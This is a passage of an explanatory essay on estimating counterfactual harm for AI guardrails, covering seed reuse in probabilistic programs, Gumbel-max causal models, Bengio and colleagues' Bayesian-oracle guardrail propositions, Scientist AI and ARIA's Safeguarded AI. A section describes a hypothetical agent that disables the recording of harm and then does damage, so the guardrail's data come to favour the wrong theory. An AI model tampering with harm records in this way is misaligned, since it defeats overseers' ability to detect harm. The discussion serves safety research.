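With the same draw, everyone who would survive untreated (u below 0.5) also survives with the drug (u below 0.8), so the drug kills nobody who would have lived. With a fresh draw, the two outcomes are independent, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. With the reversed draw, the drug kills everyone whose u is 0.2 or less, all of whom would have survived untreated.

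All three programs predict the same survival rates, so no trial of the drug could distinguish between them. Their harm rates fall at the two ends and the middle of the 0 to 20% range consistent with the trial results. The same-draw program behaves like treatment 1 and the fresh-draw program like treatment 2. The reversed-draw program behaves like a version of treatment 2 in which only robust patients can be allergic.

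A programmer can switch between these programs by accident. Software usually generates random numbers from a seed, and reusing the seed repeats the same numbers in the same order. Suppose the run with the drug uses one extra number early on, to decide whether the patient gets a rash. Every later step then uses the next number in the sequence instead of the one it would have used, so survival in effect depends on a fresh draw, and the reported harm rises from 0 to 10%.

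Fresh draws also make the program count luck as harm, as in the case of the two revolvers. If it compares the drug with an identical drug in a different box and redraws everything, 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of patients die with the first box but live with the second.

### Counterfactuals in probabilistic programs

Probabilistic programming languages let a user write a model as a program with random draws, enter some observations, and have the software infer the unobserved draws. Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) knew of no major system with built-in support for counterfactuals, so they wrote one, *MultiVerse*. It carries out Pearl's three steps by sampling. It runs the program many times and weights each run by how well it fits the observations. It then changes the action in every run, recomputes only what the action affects, and averages the results using those weights.

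In one of their examples, X and Z are standard normal variables and Y is X + Z plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Someone observes that Y is 1.23 and asks what it would have been if Z had been −2.52. Given that observation, X and the noise add up to about 1.03 on average, so the expected answer is about −1.50. If the program keeps X but redraws the noise, the expected answer becomes about −2.32.

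When the system recomputes a run, it redraws every random choice downstream of the action unless the programmer has made the noise a separate variable. This is why Perov and colleagues require explicit noise. For the drug, the line "survive with probability 0.8" therefore gives a harm of 10%. If the code instead draws u beforehand and then checks whether it is below 0.8, the harm is zero, even though both versions make the same predictions.

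Explicit noise makes inference harder because a run fits an exact observation only if the noise has the right value. In the example with X, Y and Z, 1,000 runs of the program with a simple method gave about as much information as 15 ideal runs. Choosing the noise to match the observation raised the figure to more than 800. Perov and colleagues also tested their system on 1,000 randomly generated SCMs, with an average error of about half a percentage point at 5,000 runs. They took the correct answers from the same SCMs, so the test shows that the system calculates accurately but is not evidence about any real process.

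A program in ProbLog, a language that combines logic with probability, consists of random facts and fixed rules. *Would life be more interesting if I were in AI?* (2023) defines counterfactuals for these programs using two copies of the rules that share one set of random facts. The observations go into one copy and the intervention into the other. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) uses the same construction in one of its proofs.

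A programmer could write the SCM for treatments 1 and 2 in ProbLog, with robustness, resistance and allergy as random facts. The harm figures would still depend on assumptions, such as the rule that an allergic reaction kills robust patients too. But a doctor could read and dispute that rule, whereas the assumption in the seed example was hidden in the order of the random numbers.

### The Gumbel-max construction

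Many world models choose among more than two outcomes, such as the possible next states of a patient. The usual sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome and checks where u falls. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that even the order of the segments then affects the counterfactuals. Their example has four outcomes:

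| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual action | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative action | 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, u must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative action would have led to outcome 4. The first answer is strange because the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged.

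To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action could have produced outcome j only if switching to that action multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. In the example, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

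The Gumbel-max construction satisfies this condition. The program gives each outcome j a score,

log pj + gj, where gj = −log(−log uj),

and the outcome with the highest score occurs. Here pj is the outcome's probability, and each uj is a separate uniform draw. The noise terms gj follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, which makes each outcome win with exactly its intended probability. For a counterfactual, the program keeps the noise terms, replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action, and finds the highest score again.

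An observer sees only which outcome occurred, so the program has to infer the noise. The simplest method is to draw sets of noise terms and discard those that would produce a different outcome. A faster method draws the highest score first, then draws the other scores from distributions cut off at that value. In the four-outcome example, there is a 77% probability that outcome 2 would still have occurred and a 23% probability that outcome 4 would have replaced it.

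Under this construction, the drug's harm is zero. Without treatment, survival and death each have a probability of 0.5, so a patient survives if the noise term for survival is larger than the one for death. With the drug, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, which raises the score for survival and lowers the score for death, so anyone who would have survived untreated also survives with the drug.

This holds for every stable mechanism, because Oberst and Sontag prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are two actions and two outcomes. Stability rests on the intuition that an action would not have prevented an outcome it makes more likely. This intuition is sensible for many purposes, but treatment 2 is an exception, and a guardrail using Gumbel-max would score it as harmless.

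The result also depends on how finely the model divides the outcomes. Suppose the records for treatment 2 distinguish deaths from the disease, which occur only without treatment, from deaths caused by the drug. There are now three outcomes, and Gumbel-max gives a harm of 1/18, or about 5.6%. For treatment 1, where every death is from the disease, it still gives zero. The extra detail brings the estimate for treatment 2 closer to the 10% in the SCM described earlier, but still well below it.

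Oberst and Sontag intended a more modest use, finding cases for an expert to review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, and learned a treatment policy from the remaining records. The learned policy was much worse than the doctors' policy, but standard evaluation methods rated it higher. Counterfactual evaluation was just as optimistic, with an estimate that about 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the learned policy.

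One of those patients had dangerously low glucose when the learned policy would have stopped treatment. In all five counterfactual replays, the patient left hospital. The model had no glucose data and had learned that patients whose other vital signs are normal usually go home once treatment stops. An expert with access to the patient's chart could spot the mistake. The outcome probabilities were wrong in this case, and changing the sampler would not have corrected them.

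### Replaying a language model

A language model also samples from a list of outcomes, choosing each word or word fragment from a large vocabulary. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use this to ask what a model would have written if someone had edited the model first. They infer the random noise behind a sentence the original model wrote, then replay that noise through the edited model.

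One edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. On 75 sentences that mentioned both the museum and Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and the rest left it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and the founder became a pope. When sentences began with unrelated openings from Wikipedia, even the most precise edits changed 10% to 15% of the text, measured by edit distance.

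The size of these side effects depends partly on the sampler. If the random numbers were drawn afresh, even an unedited model would usually continue the sentence differently. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms would fit the model's probabilities equally well, and they justify theirs by its simplicity and by precedent in research on human choice. If the software that wrote a sentence used a different sampler, replaying its actual random numbers could produce a different text.

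The link to reality is even weaker when a language model simulates a person. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from a reference text and uses it to generate counterfactual student writing and control how closely the new text resembles the reference. This may help produce examples, but students do not choose words by adding Gumbel noise to scores, so the new text is not good evidence of what a particular student would have written.

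### Two worlds that no data can separate

Better training does not remove the ambiguity. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this with two models of an outcome between 0 and 1, such as a recovery score. Let U be uniform on that interval. The pairs of potential outcomes (Y0, Y1) are

(U, U) in one model and (U, 1 − U) in the other.

Under either action, the outcome is uniform in both models. No number of records that each show one action and one outcome can therefore distinguish the models, even if the actions were assigned at random. If a patient scores 0.9 under the default, the score under the alternative would have been 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other. The guess for the alternative score with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, whatever the patient's actual score.

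The paper does not calculate harm, but it follows in one line. If utility equals the score, the expected harm of the alternative is the average of max{0, Y0 − Y1}. In the (U, U) world this is zero. In the (U, 1 − U) world it is

∫ (2u − 1) du from u = 1/2 to u = 1, which equals 1/4.

The expected benefit there is also 1/4, so the average effect is zero in both worlds. The two worlds are the same-draw and reversed-draw programs again, with a continuous outcome. They correspond to the two opposite assumptions of Kawakami and Tian.

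A second theorem covers generative models that turn noise into outcomes through an invertible function. Such a model can recover the exact noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it under another action. But relabelling the noise separately for each action, for example by replacing u with 1 − u for the drug only, gives a model that fits the data just as well and produces different counterfactuals. Training matches the model to the distribution of outcomes under each action, so it does not determine which noise value under one action corresponds to which value under another.

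### What restores an answer

Connecting the two actions requires further information, and the most reliable source is the mechanism itself. In the coin bet, anyone who has read the house's rules and seen the coin knows what the other guess would have paid. Engineers can sometimes learn the connection by repetition, if the hidden influence persists. A worn motor stays worn, so they can try both commands on it. Repetition isn't possible with a fatal illness, because a patient who has died can't be given the other treatment.

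Partial knowledge of physics can also help. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, changing the heading shifts the boat's position by nearly the same amount in any current, provided that the time step is short. The estimate is then

observed outcome + predicted outcome under the alternative − predicted outcome under the actual action.

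The observed outcome shows what the current did, and an ordinary world model predicts the effect of the new heading. With this correction, the model explained 86–96% of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%, in four simulated tasks that included a robot hand and an arm. In a related test, a planner with the correction found the command that would have reached the goal in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but had no information about what had happened in the event.

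The method assumes separate forces, which data can sometimes refute but never confirm. This assumption fails for collisions and for a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. It also weakened in the boat example when the current varied over short distances. The method explained 77% of the variation in the boat's drift when eddies were at least 10 boat lengths long, but only 21% when they were as short as 1.25 boat lengths. In the (U, 1 − U) world, the method's average squared error is four times that of always guessing 0.5.

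This method gives every event with the same starting state the same shift, so if utility increases linearly with the outcome, the method never detects harm from an action with a positive average effect. It can still detect harm when utility depends on thresholds. In a channel with rocks on both sides, for example, a shift to the right saves a boat drifting left but wrecks one drifting right. The method doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes. If survival is coded as 1, adding a drug's average effect of 0.3 to an untreated survivor's outcome gives 1.3, which is meaningless.

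Another option is to restrict the class of models. In a bijective model, each action's equation is invertible, so the observed outcome determines the noise. Invertibility alone does not single out one model, since Y1 = U and Y1 = 1 − U are both invertible. If the outcome must also increase with the noise under every action, only the (U, U) model remains. Individuals then keep their rank when the action changes, which gives the lowest harm that the data allow. Kawakami and Tian prove that this strict assumption is stronger than their own rank assumption and note that it fails for discrete outcomes. For example, a patient who survives without treatment could have had any u below 0.5, so the outcome does not determine the noise.

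Neural causal models, which *Counterfactual World Models* cites in passing, can help test whether the available assumptions are enough to identify a query such as harm. They use neural networks as the equations of an SCM with a given causal diagram. The test trains two of these models to fit the same data, while making the harm as low as possible in one and as high as possible in the other. For the drug, the two values would end up near 0 and 20%, and the result should be reported as that range. If the values agree, that is evidence that the harm is identifiable, but not proof, because training may have failed to find a more extreme model.

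### Exact replay and the real world

We can replay each of the three drug programs exactly and get the correct answer about that program, but at most one of them can be right about the patients. Richens and colleagues define harm relative to an SCM of the environment, so a guardrail that uses a learned simulator calculates harm in the simulated environment.

The tests in *Counterfactual World Models* have the same limitation. The researchers obtained the true counterfactuals by restoring the simulator to an earlier state and running a different command with the same disturbance. This fairly tests whether the method can recover the simulator's counterfactuals from images. But each disturbance was a fixed offset to a command or a target position, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of disturbances and measured quantities may favour roughly additive responses. A real robot whose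 motor weakens under load would behave differently.

A replay comes close to the truth when someone has recorded the real noise and knows how the action combines with it. Alice's $80 investment is such a case. If she had invested $80 million, her order would have changed the prices, so replaying the recorded prices with a different order would give the wrong answer.

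## A Bayesian guardrail: estimating harm before an action is taken

Replaying a simulator gives the harm of an action in one model of the world. A guardrail for an AI agent will usually have many models that fit its data, and their estimates of the harm from a proposed action may differ. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (revised 2025), Bengio and colleagues look for an estimate that is unlikely to fall below the true probability of harm, even though the true model is unknown.

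Each model is called a theory, and the theories are like a committee of experts who all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but we don't know which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it can underestimate the danger when the right member is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's. In practice some theories fit the data better than others, so the guardrail also needs each theory's posterior, which is its probability given the data. By Bayes's rule, the posterior is proportional to the theory's prior (its probability before any data) multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the data.

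In Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI design, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the safety specification, and the guardrail is the verifier. The guardrail checks one proposed action at a time while the system runs, because nobody could test every possible situation in advance.

### Independent data: Proposition 3.3

The first main result, Proposition 3.3, makes four assumptions:

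- Every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution.
- The theories form a list, which may be infinitely long.
- The true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero.
- No two theories give the same probabilities to all observations.

Under these assumptions, the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory. It picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. After some finite number of observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

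The proof takes one line. Let w and q be the posterior and the probability of harm for the chosen theory, and w\* and q\* the same quantities for the true one. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, w\* ≥ w. The chosen theory has the highest product, so wq ≥ w\*q\*. Therefore

w\*q ≥ wq ≥ w\*q\*,

and dividing by w\* gives q ≥ q\*. The proposition does not specify how many observations this takes, and until then the figure can be too low.

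Without the third assumption, the posterior may never converge. Suppose that a fair coin generates the data, but the guardrail's only two theories are that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands tails 60% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

### Data that depend on earlier actions: Proposition 4.5

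An agent's observations are rarely independent draws, because its earlier actions affect what it sees later. Proposition 4.5 therefore drops the first and fourth assumptions. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior.

Bengio and colleagues explain this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. They prove that the price does not rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the stock. The chance that the price ever grows twentyfold is therefore at most one in twenty, since otherwise an investor could expect to profit by selling at that point.

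The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories it keeps. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so its estimate is never below the true theory's probability of harm.

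Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and the designers want the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. They must then set α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. But they don't know which theory is true, so they have to choose an α small enough for every theory they take seriously. If there are infinitely many such theories, no α is small enough for all of them, because the priors must shrink towards zero.

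### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms and learns from the rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with a random set of up to 10 features that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each actual reward is that average plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have the same prior.

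If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends in a death. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

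They ran 10,000 episodes with four guardrails. Each blocks an arm if its figure for the probability of an explosion exceeds a limit.

| Guardrail | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | True probability | Almost no deaths with strict limits, many with a limit of 0.1 |
| Averaging | Average over theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths with strict limits, frequent deaths with looser ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
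| Proposition 3.3 | Theory with the highest product | About as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α |
| Proposition 4.5 | Highest figure among the theories kept | Few deaths and little reward if α is near 0, frequent deaths if α is near 1, and results like those of averaging in between |

Even the cheating guardrail, which uses the true probability of harm, allows many deaths when the limit is 0.1. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of 25-step episodes would end in one. To keep the risk for a whole episode at 10%, the limit for each step would need to be about 0.4%.

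Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate from Proposition 4.5 is at least as high as the true probability. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the proposition guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In the experiment, the estimate was high enough much more often than the proposition guarantees. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually produced an underestimate. The overall success rate was high because of the safer arms, where an underestimate matters less.

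The agent can learn about explosions from its rewards, because a reward above the threshold causes one. Two hidden lists can predict identical rewards for all ten arms, which violates the fourth assumption, but they then imply the same danger for each arm. The experiment therefore did not test theories that predict the same data but different harm.

### Two theories with the same predictions

A counterfactual definition of harm creates theories of this kind. Bengio et al. allow such definitions, citing Richens et al. and Beckers et al.

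Suppose the default arm in the bandit explodes with probability 20% and the proposed arm with probability 30%. If harm means that the proposed arm explodes when the default arm would not have, the probability of harm can be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on how the noise in the two arms is related. The agent can pull only one arm at a time, so it can never learn from its rewards which figure is right.

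The consequences for the guardrails are easiest to see in a small example, which is not from the paper. Take the earlier trial, with survival rates of 50% without a drug and 80% with it. The guardrail's limit on counterfactual harm is 0.10, and it considers two theories:

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Survive either way | 45% | 30% |
| Survive only with the drug | 35% | 50% |
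| Survive only without the drug (harm) | 5% | 20% |
| Die either way | 15% | 0 |

Both theories predict the same survival rates. By Bayes's rule, data change the odds between two theories only if one theory predicted the data better than the other. The odds here stay at nine to one for ever, and the guardrails' figures stay the same too:

| Guardrail | Figure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.065 | Permit |
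| Proposition 3.3 | 0.05 (products 0.045 for A and 0.02 for B) | Permit |
| Proposition 4.5, α above 0.1 | 0.05 | Permit |
| Proposition 4.5, α at most 0.1 | 0.20 | Block |

If theory B is true, the first three guardrails permit an action whose harm is twice the limit, and data from a million more patients would not change the decision. This does not contradict Proposition 3.3, because its fourth assumption excludes this pair of theories, but a designer who relied on the proposition without checking that assumption would have a false guarantee.

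The averaging guardrail is defensible, because 6.5% is the right probability of harm for someone who considers theory A nine times as likely as theory B. But that opinion determines the decision, and no data can correct it. The averaging guardrail blocks the drug only if theory B's prior is above one third, and the guardrail from Proposition 3.3 blocks it only if that prior is at least one fifth.

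With α at 0.1 or below, the guardrail from Proposition 4.5 correctly blocks the drug if theory B is true and is too cautious if theory A is true. The formal guarantee for theory B requires α to be below 0.1δ, or 0.005 for 95% confidence. The extra margin protects against data that temporarily favour other theories. With only these two theories, the posteriors never change, so an α of 0.1 is enough. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which divides the highest product by δ times the true theory's prior. If theory B is true and δ is 0.05, this bound is 0.045/0.005 = 9, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

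The fourth assumption can also fail because of ordinary ignorance. If nobody has ever tried an action, two theories may fit all past observations equally well but predict different effects for that action. Trying it would distinguish the theories, although it might be dangerous. By contrast, giving the drug to more patients would not distinguish theories A and B.

### Tampering with the record of harm

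Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of theories in a passage on tampering. In the first theory, which is true, the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred. In the second, it equals 1 when harm has been recorded. While the recording works, the theories make the same predictions, so the data don't change their prior odds. If an agent disables the recording and then does damage, the data show no harm. Only the second theory predicted this, so the data now favor it over the true one.

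The proposed remedy is to set α low enough that the guardrail keeps both theories until the recording first fails. If tampering itself is harmful under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first tampering attempt.

Keeping both theories works better here than in the drug example. An agent can usually do its job without touching the records, so a ban on tampering rarely interferes with its work. But banning every drug that might be killing people who would otherwise have lived could lead to many deaths, because the ban would also block drugs that harm nobody.

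Theories A and B would make different predictions if each patient's file stated whether the drug had harmed the patient. But nobody can observe counterfactual harm, so a doctor filling in the file would have to judge what would have happened without the drug. The guardrail would then learn how doctors judge harm. This is useful if they understand the drug's mechanism, but a mistaken belief they share about it would make the guardrail's estimates misleading.

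### What a designer can do about theories the data cannot separate

Designers have several ways to avoid letting an untestable prior decide. The figures for treatments 1 and 2 show how much the choice matters:

| Figure used by the guardrail | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of death | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Increase in deaths over no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
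| Upper bound on counterfactual harm | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm with a known mechanism | 0 | 10% | 0 |

The simplest choice is to define harm by outcomes. Theories that predict the same outcomes for an action then assign the same harm to it, so both propositions can work as intended. With a 10% limit on deaths, however, the guardrail would block both drugs and also block giving neither. Such a limit makes sense only if at least one available action is nearly safe. Measuring the increase in deaths over the default permits both drugs, but it misses the 10% of patients who die with treatment 2 and would have lived without it.

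Another choice is to keep the counterfactual definition and use the upper bound that trial data allow. Proposition 3.3 still applies because its underlying lemma holds for any bounded, non-negative function of a theory, not only for a probability of harm. A designer can therefore merge theories A and B into a single theory with survival rates of 50% and 80%, and assign it the upper bound of 20%. Merging all such groups of theories restores the fourth assumption. If the other assumptions hold, the guardrail's figure will eventually stay at or above the true upper bound, and therefore at or above the true probability of harm. However, the guardrail will block treatment 1 unless doctors can divide patients into groups that narrow the range of possible harm probabilities.

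A designer could instead add every mechanism that fits the data and rely on Proposition 4.5. With a small enough α, this gives the same 20% as the upper bound, because that is the highest harm any of the mechanisms allows. But unlike the upper bound, this result depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose there are 21 equally probable theories, with harms of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 20%. With α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the first ten, because the eleventh has less than a tenth of the combined probability of the first eleven. Since the theories are equally probable, their order is arbitrary, yet the guardrail reports 9% and permits the drug if the mildest come first, and reports 20% and blocks it if the harshest do.

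Finally, the designer can assume a mechanism, such as independent outcomes (a harm of 10%) or monotonicity (no harm), and exclude the rest. Either choice leaves one theory for each pair of survival rates, which satisfies the fourth assumption but may violate the third. If the assumed mechanism is wrong, the true theory has a prior of zero, so it is excluded whatever the value of α.

For a high-stakes action, the upper bound is the best starting point if the range is narrow, because it requires no assumptions about the mechanism. If the range is wide, the bound will block too many actions. The guardrail should then compare outcomes with the default and count counterfactual harm only where there is evidence about the mechanism, such as laboratory work on an allergy, because assuming a mechanism just to get a single number adds no information to the range.

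Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems. They note that some simple theories may fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. In the drug example, a doctor who prescribes treatment 1 would be such a mentor, though the prescriptions would be evidence only of what the doctor believes about the mechanism.

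### The harm that an agent itself expects

An overseer might instead try to infer from an agent's behaviour how much harm the agent expects to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how much can be inferred this way. It represents the agent's beliefs as an SCM and assumes that the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility in that SCM. The agent is "grounded" if the SCM gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the environment where the overseer observes the agent. The overseer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the SCM.

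The paper derives bounds on what such an agent would prefer in a changed environment, and on how fair and how harmful it believes its decisions to be. Its example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows that 40% of patients do well on the first and 60% on the second. Doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Two SCMs fit everything the overseer has seen:

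| Patients who do well with fixed blood pressure | First SCM | Second SCM |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 20% | 80% |
| Second treatment | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose the second treatment under the first SCM and the first treatment under the second SCM. The observed behaviour is consistent with the AI expecting an advantage of anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points from the second treatment, so the overseer can't rule out either choice.

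In some cases the bounds are narrow enough to show that a grounded agent will not take a particular unsafe decision in the new environment. But the paper concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to determine how harmful an agent believes its decisions to be.

In the earlier trial, for example, a grounded agent knows both survival rates, but its SCM could imply any expected harm from 0 to 20%. If the agent maximises survival, it prescribes the drug whatever that figure is, so an overseer can't infer the figure from its choice. The overseer could infer something if they knew the agent was averse to harm, because an agent with a harm aversion λ of 3 prescribes the drug only if it expects a harm of at most 10%.

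The paper uses these limits to argue for designing or recovering an AI system's world model instead of relying on observed behaviour. Access to the model would reveal the system's estimate of harm, though that estimate could still be wrong.

### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio's group now works on the guardrail as part of Scientist AI, a design for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims, so "a source said X" does not count as "X is true". Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A separate program selects which answers to release and uses the predictor as a guardrail.

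In the paper, designers specify a harmful event H, which they may describe in ordinary language. The paper does not adopt a mathematical definition of harm, and Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and do not resolve it. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

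This compares two interventions, so it measures something close to interventionist harm. If H is death and the decision is whether to treat, treatment 1 and treatment 2 each lower the probability of H from 50% to 20%. The log-odds fall by about 1.4 in both cases, so the guardrail permits both treatments.

Using log-odds also means that a single threshold treats a rise in risk from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from one in a million to two in a million. Both add about 0.7 to the log-odds, although the first causes 10,000 times as many extra cases.

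The log-odds rule would work badly if designers made the event itself counterfactual, for example "the patient died and would have lived without treatment". Without treatment this event cannot happen, so its probability is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity. The paper avoids infinities by replacing very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. If that minimum is one in a million, even a treatment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of counterfactual harm raises the log-odds by about 6.9, nearly ten times the increase from doubling a small risk. The guardrail would block almost everything unless designers set a very high threshold.

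The predictor would also have to estimate this probability from data that do not determine it. It aims to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which averages over causal models, so the guardrail resembles the averaging one from the bandit experiment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some causal models in their framework are impossible to tell apart, and they suggest a prior that favours models with shorter descriptions. Such a prior would give more weight to whichever of theories A and B has the mechanism that takes less code to write, although the length of the code is not evidence about how patients respond.

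The paper's main theorem doesn't cover this kind of error. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm, where harm is measured by the posterior itself. If the posterior gives theory B too little weight, the resulting estimate still counts as correct under the theorem. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers.

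The comparison also assumes that giving no answer is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues write that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy. They also warn that the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large one. Suppose that each answer raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, below a threshold of 0.1, and that the increases simply add. After 100 answers, a risk of one in a thousand would grow to about 13%. A practical system would need a risk budget for its whole period of use, which they leave to future work.

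### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The British research agency ARIA supports a programme called Safeguarded AI that comes closer to a counterfactual specification. ARIA lists the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA said it originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme aimed for quantitative guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

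The programme has since changed direction. David Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems were improving faster than expected, so it made more sense to broaden the programme's modelling and verification tools than to invest in specialised AI systems that could use them. His successor published a new programme thesis in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for fine-tuning AI models now goes to the modelling and verification tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

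The tools are meant to let people write specifications that include counterfactual queries. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could mean a limit on either the increase in the probability of a bad outcome or the probability of counterfactual harm. For treatment 2, the increase is zero and the probability of counterfactual harm is 10%, so a 5% limit would permit the drug under the first reading and block it under the second.

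A proof would not remove the ambiguity, because it shows only that a system meets the specification in a given model. A correct proof that the drug's harm is at most 5% under theory A would give no assurance if theory B were true. Ammann recognises that as AI systems take over finding and checking proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions in specifications, and research on how the people affected can help decide which risks are acceptable.

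One of the programme's technical aims is a modelling language that handles both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. This would help when data cannot determine the harm. A model could give a range of 0 to 20% for the drug's harm without giving theory A nine times the weight of theory B.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where counterfactuals are often easier to check than in medicine because engineers can often rerun a piece of software exactly. They cannot do the same with the behaviour of its users or of the attackers who respond to it.
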